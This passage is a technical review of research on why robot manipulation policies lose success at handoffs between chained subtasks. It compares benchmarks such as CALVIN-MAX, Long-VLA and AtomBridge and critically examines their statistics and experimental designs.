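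Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have already tested what happens when an instruction conflicts with a movement in progress. At real intersections, they asked driving models for a legal turn that the driver hadn't taken. With NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned on their recordings, the instruction raised the share of correct predictions by 31 points when the car was 15 metres from the stop line, 18 points at 5 metres and 3 points at the line. When they replaced the record of the car's approach with one of a parked car, the gain at the line rose to 15 points.

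The car's recent movement therefore seems to compete with the instruction, although the parked version changed both the images and the motion data. A robot that has just opened a drawer may face a similar conflict when the next instruction arrives. CALVIN's evaluator clears the policy's memory at that moment, which should weaken the conflict, but the arm's position still shows what the robot was doing.

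### Agents that didn't learn from the windows

Bad windows can't explain a fall in chain success in systems that never trained on CALVIN's windows. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose vision-language models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on ten CALVIN chains each. Each model controlled the arm by writing code, seeing the result and writing more.

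Huang and colleagues describe no training on CALVIN. The companies behind the closed models don't disclose all their training data, so some of these models may have been trained on material from the benchmark. But CALVIN's windows pair sentences with hand movements, and copying those movements wouldn't teach a model to write programs for the arm, so it is reasonable to rule out the windows as a cause of these failures.

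Of the 100 chains, 18 got through four subtasks and only 9 got through all five. Five of the ten models completed the first subtask in seven or eight of their ten chains. Astra got through the third subtask in seven chains, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 in four each, Sol in one and Fable in none. Together, these five models succeeded on the second and third subtasks about two thirds of the time, compared with 70 to 80% on the first.

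There are too few chains to show whether the failure rate rises along the chain or stays roughly constant. The observed success rate drops sharply to 50% on the last subtask, but that figure is based on 18 chains, and its 95% range is about 29 to 71%. Most of the chains that get that far also come from the strongest models.

Many of the failures have no equivalent in a policy trained by imitation. Qwen-Max produced code that failed to run in 103 of its 200 rounds, usually because of a syntax error. But of 30 chains with a complete enough record and no coding errors, 24 still failed, 11 before completing any subtask and 13 partway through.

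The agents' time limit can also make later subtasks harder. In one chain that Huang and colleagues describe, the agents had 40 rounds for all five subtasks, whereas CALVIN normally gives a policy 360 steps for each. DeepSeek's agent dropped a block while carrying it and spent rounds 17 to 27 retrieving it. It finished the chain in round 37, while Opus 5.5 needed 18 rounds. With four more rounds of delay, DeepSeek's agent would have failed near the end of the chain because it had dropped a block earlier.

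## Experiments that change the state in which a subtask starts

An experimenter could run one policy on one instruction from several starting states to measure the dependence on starting position that Mees and colleagues noticed in their baseline. HULC's trouble with arm readings is weaker evidence of this dependence, because adding the readings changed the policy, not the starting states.

A subtask's starting state consists of the pose of the arm and the arrangement of the objects. Experiments can change either or both, and moving the objects seems to reduce success more than moving the arm.

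### The same subtask alone and in a chain

*Long-VLA* (2025), which introduces a policy for long chains, also tests whether existing policies struggle with handoffs. In one setting, each CALVIN subtask runs on its own, starting from a state within the range of the training data. In the other, each subtask starts from the state the previous one left. The tested policy succeeded less often on the same subtasks when they were chained.

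This agrees with handoff shift, but the size of the effect is unclear. *Long-VLA* shows the results in charts, and the surrounding text doesn't name the policy or give the number of trials or the size of the drop. It also doesn't specify whether the objects were arranged the same way in both settings. If they weren't, the drop can't be attributed to the arm's pose alone.

The starting states in the separate trials may also have hinted at the task. If those trials began from the opening frames of human demonstrations, as CALVIN's single-task test does, the gripper may already have been near the right object. In a chain, the gripper starts near the object from the previous instruction, which gives no hint or a misleading one. Part of the drop would then come from losing the hint, even if the chain left the robot in a familiar state. Starting the separate trials from recordings of other tasks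 would remove the hint and keep the states familiar.

Another chart in the same appendix shows success on individual subtasks falling along the chain, even with the influence of earlier failures removed. It appears to show the success rate on each subtask among only the chains that completed the earlier ones. For MDT (Multimodal Diffusion Transformer), the existing policy that *Long-VLA* builds on, this rate falls from 93.3% on the first subtask to 83.9% on the fifth. A change in the mix of tasks could produce the same decline, so this chart is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two settings.

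### Moving to an object, then handling it

*Long-VLA* addresses the handoff problem by dividing every subtask into two phases, moving to the object and then manipulating it. To open a drawer, the hand first moves to the handle, then grasps and pulls it. A handoff mainly disturbs the first phase, because the hand may start anywhere on the desk. If the policy can bring the hand to roughly the same place each time, the second phase starts from a familiar state, as it would after a reset.

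To get training data for the phases, the method finds the frame in each of CALVIN's 64-frame windows where the target object begins to move, and splits the window 10 to 15 frames earlier. In the invented drawer recording, the pull begins at frame 1,030, so the split falls between frames 1,015 and 1,020. The frames before the split get a new instruction from a template, such as "move: go to the drawer handle", and the rest keep their original instruction.

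A preliminary test used one policy trained on the moving phase and a separate policy, MDT, for the interaction. The table shows conditional success, calculated from the published chain success.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDT alone | 93.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 51.1% |
| MDT with a moving policy | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 76.2% | 81.3% | 54.2% |

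The moving policy seems to remove the decline over the first three subtasks, but success then drops sharply at the fourth. Chance could explain both results. All five chain success rates for the combined version are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 chains, with 23, 22, 21, 16 and 13 still successful after each successive subtask. The 95% range around the final rate would then be about 35% to 72%.

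The full method uses one network for both phases. With each action, the policy outputs a number for the current phase, which starts at −1 for moving and becomes 1 for interaction. While the hand is moving, the policy uses the fixed camera, because the gripper camera shows little of use until the hand is close. It switches to the gripper camera when the phase changes to interaction.

The network processes its inputs as a list of short codes called tokens, and it gives each token a weight when updating the others. Let $P_{ij}$ measure how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the current phase allows token $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For an allowed token $i$, the weight on token $j$ is

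$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(P_{ij})\,m_j}{\sum_k \exp(P_{ik})\,m_k}.$$

Tokens from the hidden camera get zero weight, and the total weight is divided among the rest. The token list has the same length in both phases, so one network can learn from all the data.

Hiding the fixed camera during the interaction should help after a handoff, because its image includes every block and door that earlier subtasks moved. A gripper camera above the drawer handle shows little besides the handle, so its image can look ordinary even if the desk doesn't. *Long-VLA* also tested a version that learned which camera to hide. It hid the gripper camera 87% of the time while moving and almost never during the interaction, which is close to what the designers had chosen.

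The policy also uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on CALVIN images. Given the instruction, the detector draws a box around the target in the fixed camera's image, and the policy receives the box's position.

### Whether the gain comes from the handoff

The ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time. It uses L-CALVIN, which extends the chains to ten instructions, and two tasks on a real robot arm. The sorting task has up to eight subtasks, in which the robot puts blocks into a bowl. The cleaning task has four subtasks, which include pressing, grasping and placing. The figures are average lengths.

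| Version | L-CALVIN, D→D | Sorting | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (MDT) | 4.11 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| With separate phases | 4.42 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| With different inputs for each phase | 4.76 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With one network and masking | 4.81 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

In simulation, dividing the phases and changing their inputs account for nearly all the gain. On the real robot, the last step adds the most. It lets both phases train the same network again, which probably helps more with only 200 demonstrations per task and two hours of unlabelled play.

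None of these steps changes only the starting state. Cutting the data at the phase boundary pairs the hand's approach with a sentence that describes it. This also reduces segmentation noise, which should improve the first subtask of a chain as much as the fifth. The detector would help from any starting state because it gives the policy the target's location. *Long-VLA* attributes the gain from phase-specific inputs mainly to the detector and to hiding the fixed camera during the interaction. Other combinations of inputs scored between 3.65 and 4.66, so the choice of inputs alone can shift the result by more than the improvement over MDT.

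The new cut also doesn't remove all the noise. In the annotated window that starts at frame 982, the first 19 frames still show the block-sliding task, now paired with an instruction to move to the drawer. The method as described makes only one cut per window, so it doesn't move the trailing frames either.

The benefit grows with the length of the chain, but it would also do so if the method helped every subtask equally. *Long-VLA* treats the growth as a sign of robustness over long tasks. The theory section's two-by-two design would be more informative, because a method that mainly repairs handoffs should raise success much more from carried-over starts than from demonstration starts.

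The same method also raised HULC's average length from 2.65 to 3.30, so the gains aren't specific to MDT. That comparison may not use ten instructions, because 2.65 is also HULC's published average for ordinary five-instruction chains in D→D. In any case, L-CALVIN scores shouldn't be compared with ordinary CALVIN scores, because L-CALVIN drops CALVIN's rule against putting two tasks from the same broad category in one chain. This change roughly triples the number of tasks that involve handling blocks.

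An experiment on the real robot comes closer to changing only the state in which a subtask starts. After the robot put a cube into the bowl, the experimenters moved the next target, changed the lighting and added distracting objects. They made similar changes in the cleaning task after the robot pressed a button. The base policy's success on the following subtask fell by about 50%, while the new policy still succeeded about 80% of the time.

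The experimenters made these changes at a handoff, but a handoff would not normally cause them. Putting one cube in a bowl doesn't change the lights or bring new objects to the table. An earlier subtask does leave the arm in an unusual pose, but the experimenters left the arm where the policy had put it. The result shows that altering the scene easily disrupts the base policy, but not how often the policy's own actions alter the scene that much.

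### Three runs with the same history

Pakdamansavoji changed the starting state in CALVIN chains under much tighter control. Each case in the CALVIN-MAX benchmark specifies a chain, one affected instruction, and one change. The policy then runs the chain three times.

- In the unchanged run, nothing unusual happens.
- In the early-change run, the simulator replays the same commands up to the start of the affected instruction and then makes the change.
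- In the mid-motion run, the replay continues into the affected instruction, usually until the gripper is within 6 cm of the object, and the same change comes then.

Let $Y^B$, $Y^P$ and $Y^M$ be the success rates on the affected instruction in the unchanged, early-change and mid-motion runs. The total effect splits exactly into two parts:

$$Y^M - Y^B = (Y^P - Y^B) + (Y^M - Y^P).$$

The first bracket measures how much success falls when the robot works in a changed environment. The second measures the effect of encountering the change while the robot is already moving. The first is the useful one for handoffs because it compares the same policy, with the same instruction and history, from different starting states.

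The replays always begin from the start of the chain rather than from a saved scene. Pakdamansavoji found that CALVIN's simulator can be off by up to 1 cm after loading a saved scene, because the scene leaves out some information that the simulator keeps. A centimetre may decide whether the fingers close on a block. As a check, 293 runs were repeated without any change, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

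The benchmark has eight core changes. Five affect what the policy sees: a shifted camera, image noise, different lighting, recoloured furniture and distracting objects. The other three are physical: a moved target, a moved receptacle and an obstacle in the hand's path. Two further changes act on the robot by pushing its arm or making a held block slip from its gripper.

Pakdamansavoji tested ten released policies trained for ABC→D, including FLOWER, π0.5 and a large version of Seer. Each policy ran on 1,526 cases held back until the hypotheses and analysis were fixed. Across the core changes, success on the affected instruction averaged 69.9% in the unchanged run, 60.5% with an early change and 63.0% with a change mid-motion. The early change lowered success by about 9.4 points on average, and by between 6.0 and 13.1 points for individual policies.

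Much of that loss came from changes to the view, which have little to do with handoffs, since a subtask such as opening a drawer doesn't shift the camera. The physical changes and the push on the arm are more relevant. The table gives their average effect over the ten policies when they come at the start of the instruction, calculated here from the published figures.

| Change at the start of the instruction | Effect on success |
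|---|---|
| Target moved | −12.1 points |
| Obstacle in the hand's path | −10.1 points |
| Arm pushed by 5 or 10 cm | −3.9 points |
| Receptacle moved | −1.4 points |

These averages count a case as no difference if the change never happened, either because the chain had already failed or because there was no valid way to make the change. The simulator could move the target in only about half of its cases, so the loss in those cases was roughly twice the average. The push took place in about three quarters of its cases, so the loss in those was about five points.

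Moving the target 6 or 12 cm does far more harm than moving the arm 5 or 10 cm, even though the target's new position is visible from the first frame. This is surprising if one thinks of handoff shift as a matter of awkward arm postures. The two changes aren't perfectly comparable, because some of the moved blocks are also turned by 45 degrees, and a target drawer or sliding door is set partway along its travel. The tasks remained possible, though. In an audit of 400 changed cases from one policy, an author judged 398 feasible, none infeasible and two unclear.

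In a chain, a push that leaves a block in an unusual place could therefore matter more than the arm's final posture. But CALVIN-MAX samples its new positions at random, keeping the target visible and clear of other blocks, and a policy will not leave blocks in those places with the same frequency.

### Moving only the arm

The push is the cleanest change to a starting state among these experiments. It moves the hand and any block it is holding sideways once, in a random direction, and moves nothing else on the desk. A change of lighting, by contrast, lasts until the end of the chain.

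Average success over the ten policies was 73.0% without the push and 69.1% with the push at the start of the instruction, a loss of 3.9 points. When the push came mid-motion, the loss averaged 4.2 points, with a 95% range from 2.2 to 6.5. The two losses are too close to show an effect of timing.

This comparison doesn't estimate how much ordinary handoffs lower success, because the unchanged run has handoffs too. In both runs, the policy starts each later instruction from whatever pose it has reached, and the push adds to any displacement already there. If that pose was unfamiliar, another 5 cm may make little difference, and some pushes may move the hand closer to where a human player would have begun. Some pushes also come at the first instruction, when the arm is in its neutral pose, before any handoff.

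The push suggests that these policies tolerate small errors in the hand's position fairly well. But it only shifts the hand sideways in open space, so it doesn't test how they handle an arm caught behind a handle or pressed against a block.

Pakdamansavoji also looked at whether the effect depends on position in the chain. Early changes of all kinds lowered success by 13.2 points at the first instruction, 10.1 at the second, about 7.5 at the third and fourth, and 6.0 at the fifth. If disorder from earlier subtasks made policies fragile, we would expect the drop to grow along the chain. But more chains have already failed by the later positions, and each failed chain counts as no difference, so the drop would shrink even if the damage per change stayed the same. The mix of tasks also changes along the chain.

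One small experiment changed the instruction while the arm was already moving to carry out a different one. The policies completed the new instruction in 77 to 100% of cases when they had it from the start, and 9.4 percentage points less often on average when it arrived mid-motion (95% range 3.6 to 16.4). Only 4 of the 38 failed runs finished the old task instead, so the policies usually hadn't just ignored the new instruction.

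This resembles a handoff in which the hand is heading for the wrong object. It is harder than an ordinary CALVIN handoff because the policy kept its memory and any queued commands, and had fewer steps left. The 9.4 points therefore combine the effects of the arm's state, old plans and lost time.

### The cost on the next instruction

CALVIN-MAX also measures success on the instruction after the affected one. For this measurement, Pakdamansavoji kept only the cases in which the policy completed the affected instruction both in the unchanged run and after a mid-motion change. The table shows the results beside the effect of the push at the start of an instruction.

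| Policy | Next instruction, unchanged run | Next instruction, after a change | Difference in points | Effect of a push at the start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seer-Large | 93.6% | 88.6% | −5.0 | −5 |
| π0.5 | 91.7% | 85.3% | −6.3 | −5 |
| FLOWER | 94.8% | 88.1% | −6.7 | −3 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 61.0% | 54.2% | −6.8 | −3 |
| MoDE | 90.0% | 83.0% | −7.0 | −4 |
| RoboFlamingo | 76.2% | 69.1% | −7.2 | −1 |
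| X-VLA | 92.0% | 83.2% | −8.8 | −2 |
| GR-1 | 85.3% | 74.5% | −10.8 | −6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 77.5% | 64.9% | −12.7 | −9 |
| UniVLA | 89.0% | 72.2% | −16.8 | −1 |

All ten policies did worse on the next instruction, by 5.0 to 16.8 points. A policy can evidently complete a subtask despite a disturbance and still be more likely to fail at the next one.

The core changes stay in place until the end of the chain, so a failure on a later instruction may not be a handoff problem. If the lighting changed during the third instruction, it is still different during the fourth. The policy may fail the fourth because it works badly under that lighting, however well it finished the third.

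UniVLA's results point that way. It loses the most on the next instruction, although a push on the arm hardly affects it. It sees the desk only through the fixed camera, and a lighting change at the start of an instruction costs it about 22 points. A lasting problem with the view explains this combination better than an awkward arm pose does. (The push figures rest on 100 cases per policy, so differences of a few points between policies mean little.)

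An exploratory comparison adds the early-change run and includes only cases where the policy completed the affected instruction in all three runs. Success on the next instruction averaged 85.5% without a change, 78.0% after an early change and 77.5% after a change mid-motion. The drop seems to come from the change itself, with almost no additional effect from its happening mid-motion.

Pakdamansavoji interprets this as consistent with the changed world hurting the policy's performance again at every instruction. But the three runs also leave the robot and the objects in different states at the end of the affected instruction, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those states from the effect of the continuing change.

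Dividing the changes by type helps a little in finding the cause. After an early change to the view, success on the next instruction was 9.7 points lower than in the unchanged run. After a physical change, such as a push or a lost grasp, it was 3.0 points lower. Physical changes displace objects and the arm, so one would expect them to leave a worse start for the next subtask, yet they lowered success less. Most of the drop in success therefore probably comes from the altered view, which is still present during the next subtask.

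The smaller figure is an imperfect measure of bad end states, too. A moved block hurts the next instruction only if that instruction involves the block or the space around it, while new lighting affects every instruction. A policy working from a noisy image may also finish in an odd pose, so the handoff could account for some of the 9.7 points.

A fourth run could separate the two by restoring the lights, the camera or the block when the affected instruction ends. Any remaining loss on the next instruction would then come from the state the policy left behind. Pakdamansavoji has tried undoing a change much earlier, usually before the instruction was over. In small sets of 43 to 48 cases for three policies, the simulator moved a block and put it back ten steps later. X-VLA lost 30.2 points on that instruction when the block stayed in its new place and 11.6 when it went back. FLOWER lost 4.2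 points when the block stayed and none when it went back. The lasting change therefore accounted for most of X-VLA's loss on that instruction, while FLOWER's loss was too small to interpret.

Pakdamansavoji also estimated that the odds of failure were 1.95 times as high as normal on the next instruction and 1.67 times as high on each instruction after that (95% range 1.52 to 1.85). A policy that would normally fail 10% of the time would fail about 18% of the time on the next instruction and 16% on each later one.

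Those numbers can't show whether damage accumulates, because the statistical model uses a single value for all later instructions. It would give an average of about 1.67 whether the penalty was steady, growing or fading. A lasting change would produce a steady penalty. Two of the ten policies, 3D Diffuser Actor and RoboFlamingo, showed no clear penalty beyond the next instruction.

The comparison also can't measure the effect of ordinary handoffs, because both runs include them. The 85.5% success rate in the unchanged run already reflects any failures they cause, so the difference between the runs shows only the effect of the imposed change. Even if the lasting change were perfectly separated from the end state, the comparison would measure how sensitive the policies are to extra disturbance. Measuring the effect of a handoff itself requires a run in which the handoff has been repaired.

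### Resetting the arm between subtasks

The simplest fix would be to move the arm to a familiar pose at each handoff and leave the objects where they are. The gain in conditional success would show how much the arm's pose had been lowering it. Two searches found no published test of this on CALVIN, but that is too few searches to conclude that none exists.

The rewound run in CALVIN-MAX is somewhat similar. After the view changed mid-motion, the simulator returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction but kept the changed view. All ten policies did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than if they had carried on without rewinding. Rewinding lost the progress they had made towards the object, and Pakdamansavoji concludes that for three of the policies this progress explains the whole advantage of a late change.

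After rewinding, a policy had only the steps left over from its first attempt, typically 28 to 66 fewer than the full 360. 3D Diffuser Actor did 12.4 points worse after rewinding than when the change was there from the start, but the gap was 1.3 points when both conditions had equal time. A test that resets the arm between subtasks should therefore leave the policy its full time limit, or the lost steps will hide the benefit of the reset.

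The starting pose also has to be chosen carefully. Mees and colleagues' baseline did worse from the neutral pose than from demonstration starts. The neutral pose is also unsuitable for instructions to place or stack a block, because the gripper has to keep hold of the block while the arm moves to the starting pose. Copying a pose from recordings of the next task would again give the robot a hint about what to do. A fairer choice would be a pose from a random moment of play, with the gripper open or closed as the next instruction requires.

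Moving the arm can also make the scoring wrong. The evaluator has to wait until after the reset to record the reference scene that CALVIN uses for comparison. Pakdamansavoji found that in an early version of the benchmark, FLOWER seemed to lose 63 points when a push hit the arm while it was carrying a block, because the simulator had not updated the reference scene for some moved objects. Once the simulator updated the scene for those objects, the loss was one point.

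Resetting only the arm would leave a misplaced block where it was. A second test could reset the objects and leave the arm as it is, for example by moving each block to the nearest position found in the play recordings. In CALVIN-MAX, moving the target reduced success much more than pushing the arm did, so resetting the objects may well help more than resetting the arm.

*PhyAgentOS* (2026) let a policy recover from its current state after a subtask went wrong. In ABC→D, the share of chains completed rose from 38.9 to 45.6% for π0, from 85.3 to 89.4% for π0.5 and from 74.3 to 75.7% for X-VLA. These net gains equal 11, 28 and 5% of the chains that had previously failed.

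*PhyAgentOS* concludes that policies can recover from some failures in the middle of a CALVIN chain. At least some of the states they get stuck in therefore still allow success. But a second attempt also gives a policy more time, and because many of these policies choose their actions partly at random, it could succeed from exactly the state in which the first attempt failed. To find out whether the arm's pose was to blame, an experimenter could retry each failed subtask both from where the arm stopped and with the arm reset.

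## Evidence from other chained robot tasks

Several research groups have trained robots on clips that each show one complete task, usually to study other questions, and success still falls at handoffs. The loss can therefore occur without badly cut training windows. But its size depends heavily on what the clips leave out, and clean clips tend to leave out the movements that connect one task with the next.

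### Training a skill to stop where the next one can start

In skill chaining, each part of a long task has its own policy, and the policies run one after another. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) tested this on two simulated furniture assembly tasks, each with four subtasks. In one, a robot arm attaches four legs to a table top. In the other, it assembles a chair from two seat supports, front legs, a seat and a back.

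A scripted program supplied 200 demonstrations for each part, each covering only that assembly step. Each skill was also trained with a reward for assembling its own part. The arm returned to its initial pose after each step, so only the furniture could be in an unfamiliar position at a handoff. In early training the pieces started within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their usual places, but attaching one leg may knock the others much further away.

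An older method, policy sequencing, continues training each skill from the states where the previous one ends. Lee and colleagues argue that this gets harder along the chain, because a skill that handles more starting states also tends to end in a wider range of states, all of which the next skill must handle.

Their own method, terminal state regularization, also changes where the earlier skill stops. For each skill $i$, a small network called a discriminator gives every state a score $D_i(s)$. It learns to give 1 to states from which skill $i$ has gone on to succeed and 0 to states in which skill $i-1$ stops, by minimising

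$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{I}_i}\bigl[(D_i(s)-1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\beta_{i-1}}\bigl[D_i(s)^2\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the set of successful starts and $\beta_{i-1}$ is the set of end states. These sets can overlap. A state that is equally common in both has a best score of one half. An end state from which the next skill has never succeeded has a best score of zero.

When skill $i-1$ completes its part in state $s$, it receives an extra reward proportional to $D_i(s)$, on top of its rewards for assembling the part and for resembling the demonstrations. Attaching a leg without disturbing the rest of the workplace can therefore increase its reward. Training alternates between the discriminators and the skills, because the end states shift as the skills improve.

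With policy sequencing, the robot completed the table in 59% of episodes and the chair in none. With terminal state regularization, it completed the table in 87% and the chair in 56%. Both methods had the same number of training steps, so the gain didn't come from more practice. Lee and colleagues also plotted 300 end states of the third chair skill at several points in training. The states spread out under policy sequencing and drew together under regularization, as expected if the explanation is correct.

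With the new method, the robot attached an average of 89% of the chair's parts. This is the highest average possible when 44% of episodes don't finish the chair, so nearly all the failures must have come at the fourth part. The 77% average reported for policy sequencing doesn't quite fit a success rate of zero, because episodes that never finish the fourth part can average at most 75%. A success rate of 8% or more would fit, and the new method's improvement would still be large.

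These skills had clean clips and an arm reset at every handoff, but they still failed mostly at the end of the chain. The experiment doesn't measure the full effect of handoffs on success, because the older method had already trained each skill on its predecessor's end states.

### Changes in appearance that earlier skills leave behind

The furniture skills received the exact position of every piece. A policy that works from camera images has a further problem, because an earlier skill can change the image without changing what the next skill has to do. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this observation space shift. For example, a robot puts a potato in a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The potato doesn't prevent the move, but the bowl was empty in all the robot's training images.

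The policies learned from about 2,000 demonstrations of 44 tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks that involve a single skill, so no clip contains part of a neighbouring task. For each task, a program made a changed version by moving or adding an object, opening or closing a drawer, or putting something in a container. The change had to leave the task possible.

Yang and colleagues compared success on the original and changed tasks for three policies trained from scratch and for OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model. They report that success fell by an average of 67, 35 and 34% for the three policies and 54% for OpenVLA, relative to success on the original task. These averages cover only the tasks on which a policy did worse.

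| Policy | Tasks that got worse | Average relative loss on those tasks | Highest possible average loss on all 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RESNET-RNN | 68% | 67% | 46% |
| BC-RESNET-T | 66% | 35% | 23% |
| BC-VIT-T | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The averages in the last column are calculated as if every task that didn't get worse stayed the same. A policy may have improved on some of those tasks, so the true averages can only be lower. Selecting the tasks that got worse also favors tasks where the policy was unlucky. A policy with the same true success rate on both versions would do worse on up to half the tasks by chance, so the 50% for BC-VIT-T is weak evidence of harm. The losses for the other policies are harder to attribute to chance.

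Yang and colleagues also made two or three changes at once. Averaged over the policies, the share of harmed tasks and the size of the loss grew with the number of changes. This supports the idea that the failure rate can rise along a chain, as FLOWER's does, because changes to the scene accumulate. However, a program chose the changes in this test, and a robot's own skills may not alter the scene as much.

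In a final test, the policies ran ten chains of three skills each, and the arm returned to a neutral pose after every skill. In most cases success still fell well below the product of the single-skill rates, and an unusual arm pose can't explain that shortfall. Resetting the arm between subtasks on CALVIN would probably also leave some of the handoff loss. That remaining loss might be smaller for a policy like *Long-VLA*'s, which ignores the fixed camera while it handles an object. The policies in this test had no gripper camera.

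To add training data, Yang and colleagues replayed the demonstrations in 1,727 changed scenes and kept the replays that still worked, for a total of 57,000. After the models were trained on these, success on the changed tasks rose from 25 to 31% for BC-RESNET-RNN, fell from 67 to 54% for BC-RESNET-T and from 74 to 64% for BC-VIT-T, and stayed at 54% for OpenVLA. They conclude that wider coverage of scenes isn't enough to solve the problem.

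The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. If the new training also lowered success on the original tasks, the gap between original and changed tasks may have shrunk even where the scores fell. The replays repeat the old movements exactly, so they can teach a policy to ignore a potato but not to reach around one.

### Through the door, with the target out of view

Work on a walking robot shows more directly how the state in which one skill ends can disrupt the next. Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, trained a humanoid on six skills, including walking to an object, sidestepping through a half-open door and crouching under a table. A vision-language model breaks a request into subtasks and decides when each one is finished. A second model turns the current subtask and camera image into five seconds of planned movement, and a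 third controls the joints.

Software generated the movement in each training clip for a single skill, then rendered what the robot's camera would see. Every clip has one instruction, such as "walk to basketball", and contains no part of another skill, so the segmentation noise found in play data is practically impossible here.

Hu and colleagues tested each skill alone in 100 simulated environments and three chains of skills in 50 environments, with ten trials in each environment. Each expected rate in the table is the product of the success rates of the individual skills in that chain.

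| Chain | Expected | Simulation | Physical robot, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then walk to an object | 89% | 71% | 100% |
| Crouch, then sit on a chair | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | 87% | 64% | 50% |

Hu and colleagues report the success rate at each step of the first chain. The robot got through the door in 85% of the chains, compared with 91% when the door was the whole task. Once through the door, it reached the object in 83% of the chains, compared with 98% when reaching the object was the whole task. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the shortfall arises at the second step and 30% at the first, before any handoff. Hu and colleagues don't explain the loss at the door. The chained test used fewer environments, and the vision-language model may sometimes have ended the step too early or too late.

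They have a specific explanation for the second step. The door stands at a different angle in each scene, so the robot comes through facing in different directions, and the object can be outside its camera's view. The training clips for walking to an object always start with the object in view, because the software filtered out the rest. Studies of handoffs can rarely identify so clearly why the training data lacks certain starting positions.

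The physical robot failed in similar ways. In three of its five failures on the longest chain, it finished the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never brought the box into view. Twice it rose from the crouch and tried to sit on a sofa to its right instead of the chair.

However, the drop from 98 to 83% doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar starts alone, because a robot that can't see its target also lacks information it needs and would have to learn to search for the target. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the simulated failures began with the target out of view. This kind of failure should be rare on CALVIN's desk, where the fixed camera shows the scene throughout.

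### Moving the arm between fixed skills

In *AtomBridge*, Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper loss. They fine-tuned two general robot policies, π0 and π0.5, on 19 laboratory tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. The tasks included opening a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools DNA samples, and placing a plate of samples in it. The policies then ran simulated chains of five or eight tasks without a reset.

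The table sums the results across six chains and both policies. The counts for the second task include episodes in which the first task failed.

| Between tasks | First task | Second task | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added movement | 222 of 240 (93%) | 0 of 240 (0%) | 0 of 240 (0%) |
| Motion planning | 224 of 240 (93%) | 48 of 240 (20%) | 0 of 240 (0%) |
| AtomBridge | 225 of 240 (94%) | 187 of 240 (78%) | 58 of 240 (24%) |

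Without an added movement, neither policy ever completed the second task. This may be partly because each demonstration covered only one task. The recordings of opening a lid stopped as soon as the lid was open, so the policy had no examples of the hand letting go and moving away. The demonstrations of the next task presumably didn't begin with the hand on the lid either, so the transition was missing from both.

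CALVIN's play recordings contain many transitions, and the stronger policies tested on it complete the second subtask more than 90% of the time. The laboratory chains are therefore little help in estimating the size of the handoff loss in CALVIN. But they show that cutting clips cleanly can increase that loss if nothing else teaches the policy to move from one task to the next.

A test on a physical robot supports this reading. In the demonstrations, the end of the first task closely matched the start of the second, and π0.5 completed both in five of ten trials without AtomBridge. It had no successes from the third task on, whereas with AtomBridge it completed each remaining task in four trials. Ten trials are very few, but the policy's success fell where the end and start states differed and apparently not where they matched.

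AtomBridge does not change the policy's weights. When a task is complete or its time has run out, the system searches a stored demonstration of the next task for a "ready state", a pose from before the hand starts to handle its target. Language models then plan a route to that pose and write the commands for it. After the movement, the policy starts the next task.

The system doesn't retry failed tasks, so extra attempts can't account for the gain. It is harder to tell whether the gain comes from a better starting state or better planning. The motion-planning version also moved the arm to a starting pose from a demonstration of the next task, yet the policies completed only 20% of second tasks from there. If an unfamiliar arm pose were the whole problem, motion planning should have worked nearly as well as AtomBridge.

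AtomBridge searches for a pose close to the moment of contact, while the motion planner used the first pose of a demonstration. AtomBridge therefore carries out much of the approach itself and leaves the policy a shorter task. The planner's route may also have disturbed objects.

Pang and colleagues tested some of this on one pair of tasks, counting only trials in which the first task had succeeded. The policy completed the second task in 19 of 20 trials with the full system, in 10 of 20 when the arm moved to the ready state without a check for collisions, and in none when the system planned without a ready state to aim for.

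The quality of the planner also mattered. On the same pair of tasks, success ranged from five out of ten with the smallest language model to ten out of ten with GPT-5.2. The gain required both a better starting point and a careful route to it.

Even with AtomBridge, three quarters of the simulated chains failed at some point. Pang and colleagues note that the system doesn't restore objects or instruments that an earlier task left in the wrong state. Similarly, in CALVIN-MAX, moving a target did more harm than moving the arm.

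### Remembering what worked at a transition

Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, also keep the robot policy fixed. A language-model agent divides a household task into subtasks, moves the arm through open space and calls the policy when the gripper has to make contact. During practice, the agent writes down conditions for each transition. For example, it may have to rotate the gripper back after opening a door, before the next subtask begins, or grasp a drawer handle in a way that leaves the handle within reach for closing the drawer later.

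The BATON system completed 63.5% of trials on 26 long tasks in new layouts. Harness VLA, an earlier agent with the same language model, completed 23.1%. Both systems used the same trained policy, so training windows can't explain the difference. Both could also retry a failed contact movement, so the ability to retry doesn't explain it either.

Harness VLA and BATON each had 20 practice episodes per task, but Harness VLA had to find a solution to the whole task, while BATON practised the subtasks first and then joined them. If each subtask works on one attempt in three, a chain of five succeeds about once in 243 episodes, but succeeding once at each subtask separately takes about 15. On many of the longer tasks, Harness VLA found no working solution to store. That part of BATON's advantage comes from more efficient practice and would exist even if handoffs did no harm.

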